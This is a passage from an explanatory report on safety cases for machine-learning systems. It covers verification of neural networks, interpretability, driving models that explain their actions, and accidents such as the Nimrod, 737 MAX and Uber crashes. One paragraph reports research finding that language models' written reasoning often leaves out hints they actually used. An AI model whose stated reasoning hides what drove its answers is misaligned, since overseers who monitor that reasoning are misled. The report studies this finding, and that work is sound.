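Most of the very large difference in the middle row comes from the design argument, not the testing. Engineers who start 95% confident that there are no faults already expect at least a 95% chance of no failures over any period, and the test raises this to 96%. If the design argument is bad, the calculation will still produce a high probability.

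Bloomfield and Rushby add a second idea, bootstrapping, which gathers the evidence in stages. A new aircraft system needs assurance for a billion hours over its whole life, but only a few copies fly in the first year, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total. With prior confidence and the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to cover that year, and ten test rigs could finish them in six weeks. The 100,000 hours flown in the first year can then support a million more, and so on. If the fleet's hours grew tenfold at each stage, getting from the 10,000 test hours to a billion would take five stages.

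At each stage, the system must operate in the same conditions and either stay the same or change only in ways that preserve the original argument. A fleet that moves to freeways halfway through can't simply count its earlier hours toward its record there.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that systems with machine learning qualify for this method at all, and for the version above their doubt is easy to understand. The makers of a network for detecting stop signs have measured how often it misses one, so nobody could be 95% confident, or even 5% confident, that it never does. Without that prior confidence, the left-hand column applies.

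Prior confidence in a car with a learned controller could come from better sources. A guard that people can fully explain, such as the one that stops a truck before it reaches a wall, might justify a high value of p for the hazards it covers. The car's record would then be much stronger evidence of safety from those hazards, however opaque the main controller was. Makers could also try to justify a weaker prior belief, such as fair confidence that the rate of fatal crashes is below the human rate. This would reduce the number of miles they need by a smaller amount, and they would still have to persuade an assessor that their confidence came from something other than those miles.

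A company's release process might give outsiders a reason to trust a new version before it has driven far. Waymo's would do so if the company repeatedly predicted that a new version or a new city would be safe and later crash data matched its predictions. Several years of results on city streets suggest that this is happening. Freeway construction zones are a counterexample, because regulators had to intervene over a hazard for which Waymo had already recalled its cars.

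## Whether a trained network can be explained afterwards

Makers would have much better grounds for confidence in a trained network if somebody could examine it and find out why it behaves well. Even an explanation found this late could support a safety case. Some researchers try to prove that a network has particular properties, some study its internal workings, and others train driving models to state their reasons in words.

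### Logic that a computer worked out

The best-known test case for proof is aircraft collision avoidance. Large airliners carry a device called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots how to avoid them. To develop its next generation, ACAS X, engineers wrote a model of how aircraft move and how wrong the sensors can be, and assigned a large penalty to a collision and a much smaller one to an unnecessary alert. Instead of engineers writing the rules by hand, a program calculated the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a table.

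ACAS X can have a design rationale even though nobody chose the individual entries in its table. If a critic asks why the table contains "turn left" for a certain position, the designers can reply that turning left has the lowest expected cost under their model, and the critic can then dispute the model or the costs. So the requirement doesn't exclude a controller just because a computer worked out its logic. NVIDIA's steering network also came from optimisation, but its training minimised the difference from recorded human steering and involved no model of the road that anyone could use to argue that the result was safe.

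The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, had a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers worried that this was too much for certified aircraft computers, so they trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an array of 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

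Compressing the table into networks lost its rationale, because no weight in a network represents an expected cost. ACAS Xu is still a favourable case for proof, because engineers could compare the networks with the table, whereas a pedestrian detector has no such specification. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also accepts every value between the tested ones, and simulation can't rule out a wrong answer there.

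### Splitting a network into cases

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If the input to each ReLU is fixed as either positive or negative, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers handle easily. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no solver can try them all.

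Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with only two ReLUs, which their equations define like this:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

As an invented example, suppose that x is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative if the car is to the left, and y is the strength of the steering correction. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

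The crudest method works out the range of each quantity separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1 at once. The solver can get a better answer by splitting the problem:

- If x is zero or more, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is negative, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

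The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many values of x. If the engineers had required a limit of 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

Newer tools can often avoid the split by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general formula. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives:

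y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves the property in one step. In bigger networks the straight lines are often too loose to prove it, so the tool splits the problem and draws tighter lines for each part.

Katz and colleagues write that the output of this network always equals its input. By their equations, it equals the absolute value of the input, so an input of −1 gives 1. The mistake doesn't affect their example, which uses only inputs from 0 to 1, but it shows that people can misread even a network with two neurons.

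### What the Reluplex study proved

Earlier tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, handled 300 by putting off each split as long as possible. They found that after it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the rest.

They tested ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and others on just one. Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. It proved, for instance, that in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead, none of the 42 networks tested would advise "clear of conflict". It also proved a property of the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, for 41 networks, but timed out on four, after about 110 hours of computing.

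The counterexamples had two causes. One network gave advice that disagreed with the table, a real fault that simulations had also revealed and that the developers planned to fix by retraining. The other 35 counterexamples violated the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. They arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. A solver can check only the properties that people specify, and they may not know which ones to specify.

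A proof about a network's advice also does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Other researchers had analysed a table-based ACAS X controller to find situations in which following its advice makes a collision impossible. Katz and colleagues left connecting that analysis to the networks for future work.

### The networks that tools can handle now

Solvers have improved enormously since 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. A year later the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These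 are some of the networks in the two competitions:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple machines | 1,000 to 4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state of the machine |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a region of inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
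| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if anything from one pixel to all of them changes slightly |

The 138 million in the last row makes the tools look more capable than they are, because some of the problems in that row let only a single pixel vary. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that such methods are limited in either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that may change. The claim in the first row is the strongest because it covers every state, but the machines in that row have only two to six numbers in their state.

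Networks that tools can verify also tend to perform worse. The vision transformers, which their designers cut down to two or three layers to make proof possible, label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Kaulen has trained image classifiers so that tools could prove them robust. One labels 84% of small test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could confirm both the label and its robustness for only 66%. On a wider version of the same network, 14% of the problems were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. For comparison with the stop-sign detector in the York example, the competition's version of YOLO has a much smaller core than the original and works on images 52 pixels square.

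Memory is another limit, because the usual tools must fit a network's weights and the coefficients of their straight-line approximations on one graphics card. Vorobyov and Ilyushin nearly halved peak memory use by splitting the work between two cards, but the bounds for deeper networks became far too loose. Another way of splitting the work cut peak memory use by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged.

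Models that take text are harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a tool that can only query such a model may have to try every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ texts that are 20 fragments long. Proof is practical only when the permitted inputs have a structure the tool can exploit.

The tools also make mistakes. In 2025 one of them, NNV, reported that 190 of 200 properties of some image classifiers held, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers must have been wrong. For large networks, NNV has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Because of rounding, the same counterexample can also work on one computer and fail on another, and a proof in exact arithmetic may not quite apply to the network as the car's computer runs it.

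The report's question also applies to the verifier itself, as Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, shows. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI system that writes software. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but a good record does not justify its answers. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. It would then matter much less who or what had found the proof, as with certified control.

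### Proofs for cars and aircraft that use cameras

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has found a way to use networks for perception without specifying every image. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes how the group proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft. The researchers first assume that the vehicle would be safe if it had a perfect picture of its surroundings. They then work out how much error the perception system may introduce before safety is at risk, and call this limit a perception contract.

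A designer can show that a car will stay in its lane without knowing how the network estimates the car's position, provided the estimate's error has a known limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lane is 3.6 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, so the car has 0.9 metres to spare on each side when centred. If the controller keeps the estimated position within 0.5 metres of the centre, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, the car is never more than 0.8 metres off centre and stays in its lane.

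The proof needs three assumptions. The controller must be able to keep the estimate within 0.5 metres, which engineers can establish with conventional methods if they have a good model of the car. The limit of 0.3 metres must be right for the fog, rain and glare that the car will meet. The network must also stay within that limit, and Mitra offers only a statistical guarantee that it will. So the contract replaces the question of whether the car is safe with a narrower one that testers can answer by measurement, but the answer still depends on whether the test conditions resemble the road.

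The boiler's designer relied on a similar contract when assuming that the temperature sensor might read 2 degrees low. But the maker of a thermometer can usually explain why its error stays small, while Mitra acknowledges that his team doesn't know "exactly how the neural network does what it does".

Staying in the lane is also only part of driving. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, which has worked with the group, divides landing into lining the aircraft up with the runway and checking that the runway is clear. The method improved alignment in simulations, and in early 2024 Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft that year. An error in the aircraft's estimated position is a number that engineers can limit. It is much less clear what they would measure and limit for a network that fails to notice a truck on the runway.

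### A proof is not an explanation

The two-ReLU network shows that a proof can succeed without explaining why a network works. The solver proved that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1, but its proof does not cover x = 3. Someone who recognises that the network calculates the distance of x from 0 knows that y is 3 there. They also know why the limit of 1 held and how it would change if the permitted range changed.

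A proof that a network has some property is therefore not a design rationale, an account of the mechanism or an explanation of a decision, but it can be excellent evidence within a design rationale. If a safety case depends on the claim that ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" in a certain region, a sound proof establishes it, and a reviewer has no reason to ask how the weights produce that result. The rationale can use a proved fact without explaining it, just as it uses the measured strength of a steel.

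Tools can rarely prove the facts that a safety case needs most. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) write that verification may support low-level claims, such as robustness around one given input, but is not enough to justify the safety of a whole system. They propose using it as partial support for a modest prior belief, such as fair confidence that the network fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Failure-free operation could then strengthen that belief. They leave open how much confidence a given set of robustness proofs should give.

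### Looking inside a network

Interpretability research tries to find out how a network arrives at its outputs. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) examined what this research could add to a safety case. Their example was a system that helps doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator.

Many methods for explaining a trained network explain one decision at a time. With a medical model, for instance, a program called LIME changes a patient's data slightly in many ways, records how the output responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows which factors mattered most for that patient. Other methods look for the smallest change to the patient's data that would have reversed the model's advice, or for the training examples that influenced the model most.

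Explanation methods are useful when nobody has written down exactly what the system should do. Doctors can check whether a medical system's advice depends on sensible clinical factors, and their findings can go into the safety case as evidence. Jia and colleagues conclude that these methods are valuable but can't assure safety by themselves.

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of readable rules, so the researchers could see that it had learned that asthma lowers the risk. As Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk. A neural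 network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it, partly because it might have learned the same pattern, or a worse one that they hadn't thought of.

Here an explanation uncovered a false premise that accuracy scores could not have revealed. But the method works best for finding faults. If the doctors had found all of 500 explanations sensible, they would have had some evidence about those patients, but no argument that applied to the next patient.

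Other researchers want to work out the mechanism of a whole network. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 for a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that it represented each number as an angle and added the numbers by combining rotations, much as a clock hand that starts at 9 and moves forward 5 hours ends at 2. This explains why the network also gives correct answers for pairs of numbers that were absent from its training data.

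Nobody has done the same for a large model. In December 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, moved its interpretability team away from trying to explain neural networks completely. The researcher Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it had proven difficult to explain a model's mechanisms in full. The team had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools in its monitoring but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Anthropic works on language models, and a driving network might be easier to understand. Still, a safety case could not at present rely on a full explanation of how a large network works.

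### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks explaining a black box afterwards is the wrong goal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead. When an explanation is right 90% of the time, its users don't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

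Rudin argues that developers should build models people can read from the start. Her best-known example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. American courts have used a secret commercial formula for this, but Rudin and her colleagues found a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that was about as accurate. She thinks developers usually don't have to give up accuracy for readability with data of this kind, where each column already means something.

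A camera image is different because no single pixel means anything. Rudin's group responded with networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a hummingbird because its throat looks like that of a hummingbird in the training set. Its reasoning is easier to follow than an ordinary network's, but the network also learns what counts as looking alike. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changing an image too slightly for people to notice could alter which parts the network treated as similar.

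Jia and colleagues add that even a simple type of model becomes hard to interpret when it has too many inputs. A readable model shows people the whole mechanism, but not necessarily the reasons for its design. Nobody could give a reason for the 16-second timer at Norwich Road, even though anyone could read it. Readability does let a reviewer ask about that number, so Rudin's advice is sound wherever a readable model performs well enough. The original ACAS Xu table was arguably such a model, and the engineers gave it up to save memory.

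### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models produce an explanation in words along with a path for the car. In October 2025 NVIDIA's researchers described Alpamayo-R1, which writes a short account of the situation before planning its path. It might write, for example, that it will slow down because a cyclist is moving into the lane. NVIDIA released an open version with 10 billion parameters in January 2026. The researchers reported that on difficult scenes the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path.

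If the words a driving model produces were the real reasons for the car's actions, they would explain individual decisions far better than highlighted patches of an image do. A passenger, an investigator or a guard could read them. But people often give reasons for their behaviour that had little to do with it, and a model trained on plausible explanations might do the same.

NVIDIA's team checked whether the model's words matched its planned path. A program converted each path into simple actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and compared them with the action in the text. The team rewarded the model during training when the two matched, and reported that this improved consistency by 37%. Consistency matters because a supervisor can't rely on the announcements of a car that says it will stop and then accelerates. But consistency doesn't show that the stated reason caused the action.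 A passenger who says "we're slowing for the cyclist" each time the driver brakes is also consistent, but has no effect on the car.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Xurui Song and colleagues tested whether a driving model's written reasoning determines the path it plans. Using scenes from a large collection of recorded drives, they trained models to write out their reasoning before planning a path. They then removed different kinds of information and measured how much worse the planning became. Scores dropped sharply without the data on the car's own motion and route, but hardly changed without the written reasoning. Most of the models' attention during planning also went to the motion and route data. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not determine the path.

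That result applies to the models they trained, and Alpamayo-R1's better planning suggests that reasoning can help. But an average improvement doesn't show that any particular explanation is true. The reasoning might help the network learn better during training, for instance, even if the words have little influence on the path the car takes on the road.

A more direct test would be to edit the text before the model plans its path. If "a cyclist is moving into the lane" becomes "the lane is clear" and the car still slows down, the words did not make it slow down. If the car speeds up, the words do have an influence, but the text may still omit other factors that influenced the model. Language models often omit such factors. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet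 used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Commercial pressure may also discourage carmakers from building models that state their reasons, since writing them out takes time and a car has to react quickly. In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a driving model that drops the language step and goes directly from images to actions.

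Even a completely accurate account of each decision would not amount to a design rationale. An important reason is that when a model fails to detect a cyclist, its account of that decision will not mention the cyclist.

### When a recovered explanation would be enough

It shouldn't matter that an explanation comes after training, just as it doesn't matter if a developer writes the argument for a conventional program late.

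Suppose that researchers study a steering network like NVIDIA's and conclude that it finds the strongest boundary on each side of the road and steers midway between them (the finding is invented). This is a statement about the mechanism. To turn it into a design rationale, they would have to establish three more things:

1. The network really does this for every image it may receive within its operating conditions, and not just for the images that the researchers examined. This needs a proof, or at least a limit on how far the network can depart from the description.
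2. The strongest boundaries are the edges of the lane. This is a claim about roads, and it fails on a track with grass growing down the middle, so the operating conditions would have to exclude such tracks.
3. A car that steers midway between the edges, with the errors that the first step allows, stays in its lane. Conventional control engineering can show this, much as in Mitra's method.

An outsider could check each step and would know what to watch for once the car was in service, such as a new kind of kerb. The first step is the hard one, because highlighted images and stated reasons describe only particular cases, and current proof tools can't provide that step for networks as large as those used in cars.

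Proof and interpretability might help each other. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied very small networks that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. They proved lower limits on the networks' accuracy in many ways, from trying every input to arguments that relied on how the network worked. The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits. This suggests that a proposed explanation can be fairly tested by whether it makes a proof about the network substantially shorter. The small errors that a tidy description leaves out also added up and weakened the limits, which suggests why large networks are hard to explain.

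Makers would also have to recover the explanation again after each retraining, because the new weights may use a different mechanism. For a network that changes every month, this would be practical only if a computer could do most of the work and a small, trusted program could check the result.

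## Whether explained designs have been safer in practice

An explanation takes a lot of work to write, check and keep up to date, whether the designer supplies it beforehand or somebody recovers it after training. That work is worthwhile only if explained designs fail less often, or if engineers can correct them more easily after a failure. Accident reports can't establish how often explained designs fail, because they don't cover the systems that operated safely. But investigators examine what the designers believed, so their reports can show whether an explanation existed and where it was wrong.

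### The RAF Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed into a bay in the lower fuselage and reached a duct that was at about 400 °C. The bay had no fire suppression system. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

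The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. It listed a fire from the hot duct as Hazard H73. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both, according to the Review's executive summary (reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone. The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

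The safety case failed because it got a fact wrong. The RAF's Board of Inquiry found that it rated a fuel leak as "improbable", meaning it might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. Maintenance records showed about 40 leaks a year.

Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. So in practice the safety case rested on that record. The record was weaker than it looked, because the manufacturers had added a second hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF had flown the fleet harder since the late 1990s. A duct had also ruptured in another Nimrod in November 2004, which the Review says should have been a "wake up call".

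The design was explainable, since any engineer could have said why fuel shouldn't be near a very hot pipe, but the explanation on file was false. The Review concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss, which is plausible because the hazard had already been assigned a number. The accident is therefore weaker evidence against requiring explanations than against accepting a document as proof that somebody has thought about the hazard.

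A decade later, Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that military safety cases had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Few people at the Nimrod's base knew that its safety case existed. Haddon-Cave also warned that readers find comfort in the complexity of the diagrams engineers use to lay out safety arguments, some of which are yards long. Yet he called safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

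### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the aircraft flies at a steep angle to the oncoming air, the engines make its nose rise more easily than the regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS, a software function that turned part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

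Boeing argued in its safety assessment that MCAS could acceptably depend on one sensor. If a bad sensor triggered MCAS, Boeing expected the pilots to see the tail moving by itself, a familiar fault. They would begin to correct it within a few seconds and could then switch off the motor. Boeing therefore classed a false activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, and a system was allowed to depend on one sensor if its failure was only major.

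On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. In response, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. Another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, which killed 157.

The premise about the pilots was wrong. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested how pilots react when the tail moves by itself, but without the other alarms that a faulty angle sensor sets off. On the real flights the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, and Boeing had left the system out of their manuals.

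MCAS had also changed during development. The early version needed a second condition, a high g-force, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. The final version dropped that condition at low speeds and could move the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it activated. One bad sensor could now do far more damage, but the argument still relied on the pilots to correct the problem. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had a warning from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic.

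An engineer could explain MCAS on a single page, and the software did what its specification required. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the 737 MAX crashes a typical but egregious example of bad requirements, because Boeing had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. As at the Norwich Road level crossing, the equipment was easy to understand, but the mistake concerned the conditions it had to operate in.

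### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's experimental car had a much more complicated controller. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car recorded on the evening of 18 March 2018, as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road from the left.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
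|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

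The changing labels mattered more because, whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Two positions a second apart are enough to show that somebody is walking across a road, but the software kept discarding them. It then assumed the object would move as its type normally does, and vehicles and bicycles normally travel along their lane.

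The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second while the car checked the danger or the operator took over. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began. If it could no longer avoid a collision after the delay, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, because the designers had not provided for braking hard just to soften an impact.

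The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules affected the crash. When the radar first detected the woman, the car was about 108 metres from the point of impact, and it could have stopped in about 41 metres within Uber's limits on braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 metres left. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, so even without the one-second wait, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast. With that change and no wait, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, assuming the brakes responded instantly.

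Uber had no formal safety plan, so nobody had written down why testing the car was safe. The unstated assumption was that an attentive operator would catch whatever the software missed. Uber made this less likely in the autumn of 2017, when it cut the crew from two people to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's interfered with each other. Uber had evidence that operators were not always attentive, since its occasional video checks had caught 18 of them breaking the rule on mobile phones in less than a year. While the car was moving, the operator in Tempe spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk management as a contributing cause.

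People wrote the rules about memory and delayed braking, and investigators could describe them exactly, so the crash can't be blamed only on a controller that nobody could explain. It may well have been hard to say why the perception software took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The system also did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them and operators routinely encountered them. Anyone trying to write a safety case would have had to compare the system's design with what operators were trained to expect and saw on the road.

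### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases, which she examined in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists three problems she has identified. The people who write safety cases look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached, and tend to ignore the rest. They often start after the design is finished, when problems are expensive to fix. They may also treat the document itself as the goal.

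The three accidents support the complaint about confirmation bias. In each case, evidence against the crucial premise existed before the crash. The RAF had records of fuel leaks, Boeing had the simulator test and Uber had the videos. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

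But only the Nimrod had a safety case of the kind that Leveson criticises. Boeing went through conventional certification, and Uber wrote no safety argument. The bias seems to come from wanting a project to go ahead, so abolishing safety cases wouldn't remove it. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin said he knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety-case assessors. He saw no systematic difference in how the two groups judged it. This is one expert's experience, and it concerns the people who assess safety cases, whereas Leveson worries mainly about those who write them.

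Defenders have also changed the method. Bloomfield and Rushby's version, Assurance 2.0, requires developers to look for defeaters, such as the limescale that could overturn the boiler argument, and to resolve them. Developers can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe, and assess how strong it is.

Hawkins builds the same idea into a procedure. The developer writes one level of the argument and must challenge it before writing the next. For an insulin pump, the top claim might be that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The level below has a claim for each known hazard: too much insulin, too little, and infection. Before supporting these claims, the developer asks what would show each one to be false and whether the list of hazards is complete.

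Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge, and a reviewer could have raised both about the Nimrod. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as 40 leaks a year when the claim is that leaks are improbable. An undercutting challenge shows that the reason for a claim is bad, but leaves open whether the claim is true. For example, "The fleet has flown safely for 30 years" is a bad reason to trust refuelling equipment that the aircraft had carried for only part of that time.

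Someone must be willing to make a challenge, so Hawkins adds an independent review, which may take place several times during development. QinetiQ's example shows that formal independence is not enough. Tim Kelly, who developed much of the method for writing safety arguments, warns that projects often lack anyone with the skill to criticise their assumptions, and Haddon-Cave endorses this warning.

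The other safeguard is to analyse hazards before arguing that the system is safe. In the process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for critical systems, hazard analysis is the third of eight steps and the safety case is the last. This order stops people from choosing hazards they already know how to address, and lets them change the design before changes become expensive. However, the Nimrod's fire hazard was on the list, and Boeing had considered a false activation of MCAS. In both cases, the organisation misjudged how likely the hazard was or how people would cope with it, so a list of hazards should be challenged as hard as the argument.

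### The evidence that explanation helps

The strongest evidence in favour is the record of airliners, in which nobody has traced an accident to flawed software development. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the methods behind it as slow and expensive but quite elementary, mainly reviewing code, analysing it and testing it. They trace the failures of modern aircraft to the requirements instead. (They write "all modern aircraft failures", but presumably mean those in which such systems played a part, since aircraft also crash for other reasons.)

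This record is impressive, but it covers only whether the software meets its specification, which is part of what a designer has to explain. The 737 MAX crashes do not count against it, because the software did what was specified. Passengers' safety also depends on the requirements being right, and explanations have failed to ensure that.

Explanation is also not the only reason for aviation's successes. Aviation rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a backup or a trained crew should be able to handle a fault in one system. Rushby also stresses that, after certification, airlines report incidents promptly, investigators study them, and the US regulator orders corrections or, in extreme cases, grounds a fleet, as it did in January 2013 after battery problems on the Boeing 787. He cites a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes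 a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. All of these measures could make an unexplained controller safer too. There is also no comparison group, because no airline has flown millions of passengers with critical software that nobody could explain.

Offshore oil offers a before-and-after comparison. Britain introduced safety cases for oil platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people in 1988. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea have since stopped. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* also cites North Sea data, and replies that Leveson had not shown that safety cases don't work. But the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time, and companies improved their equipment.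 Large accidents are also rare, so a period without them may be partly luck. Safety cases may have helped, but we can't tell from these data how much.

Researchers have done little to separate these causes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, looked for research on whether safety cases are a better use of money than other safety work, and judged the evidence "poor". The main earlier study relied on published literature and interviewees' accounts of their own experience. Success stories from large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, which did much to develop safety cases, so this criticism comes from within the field.

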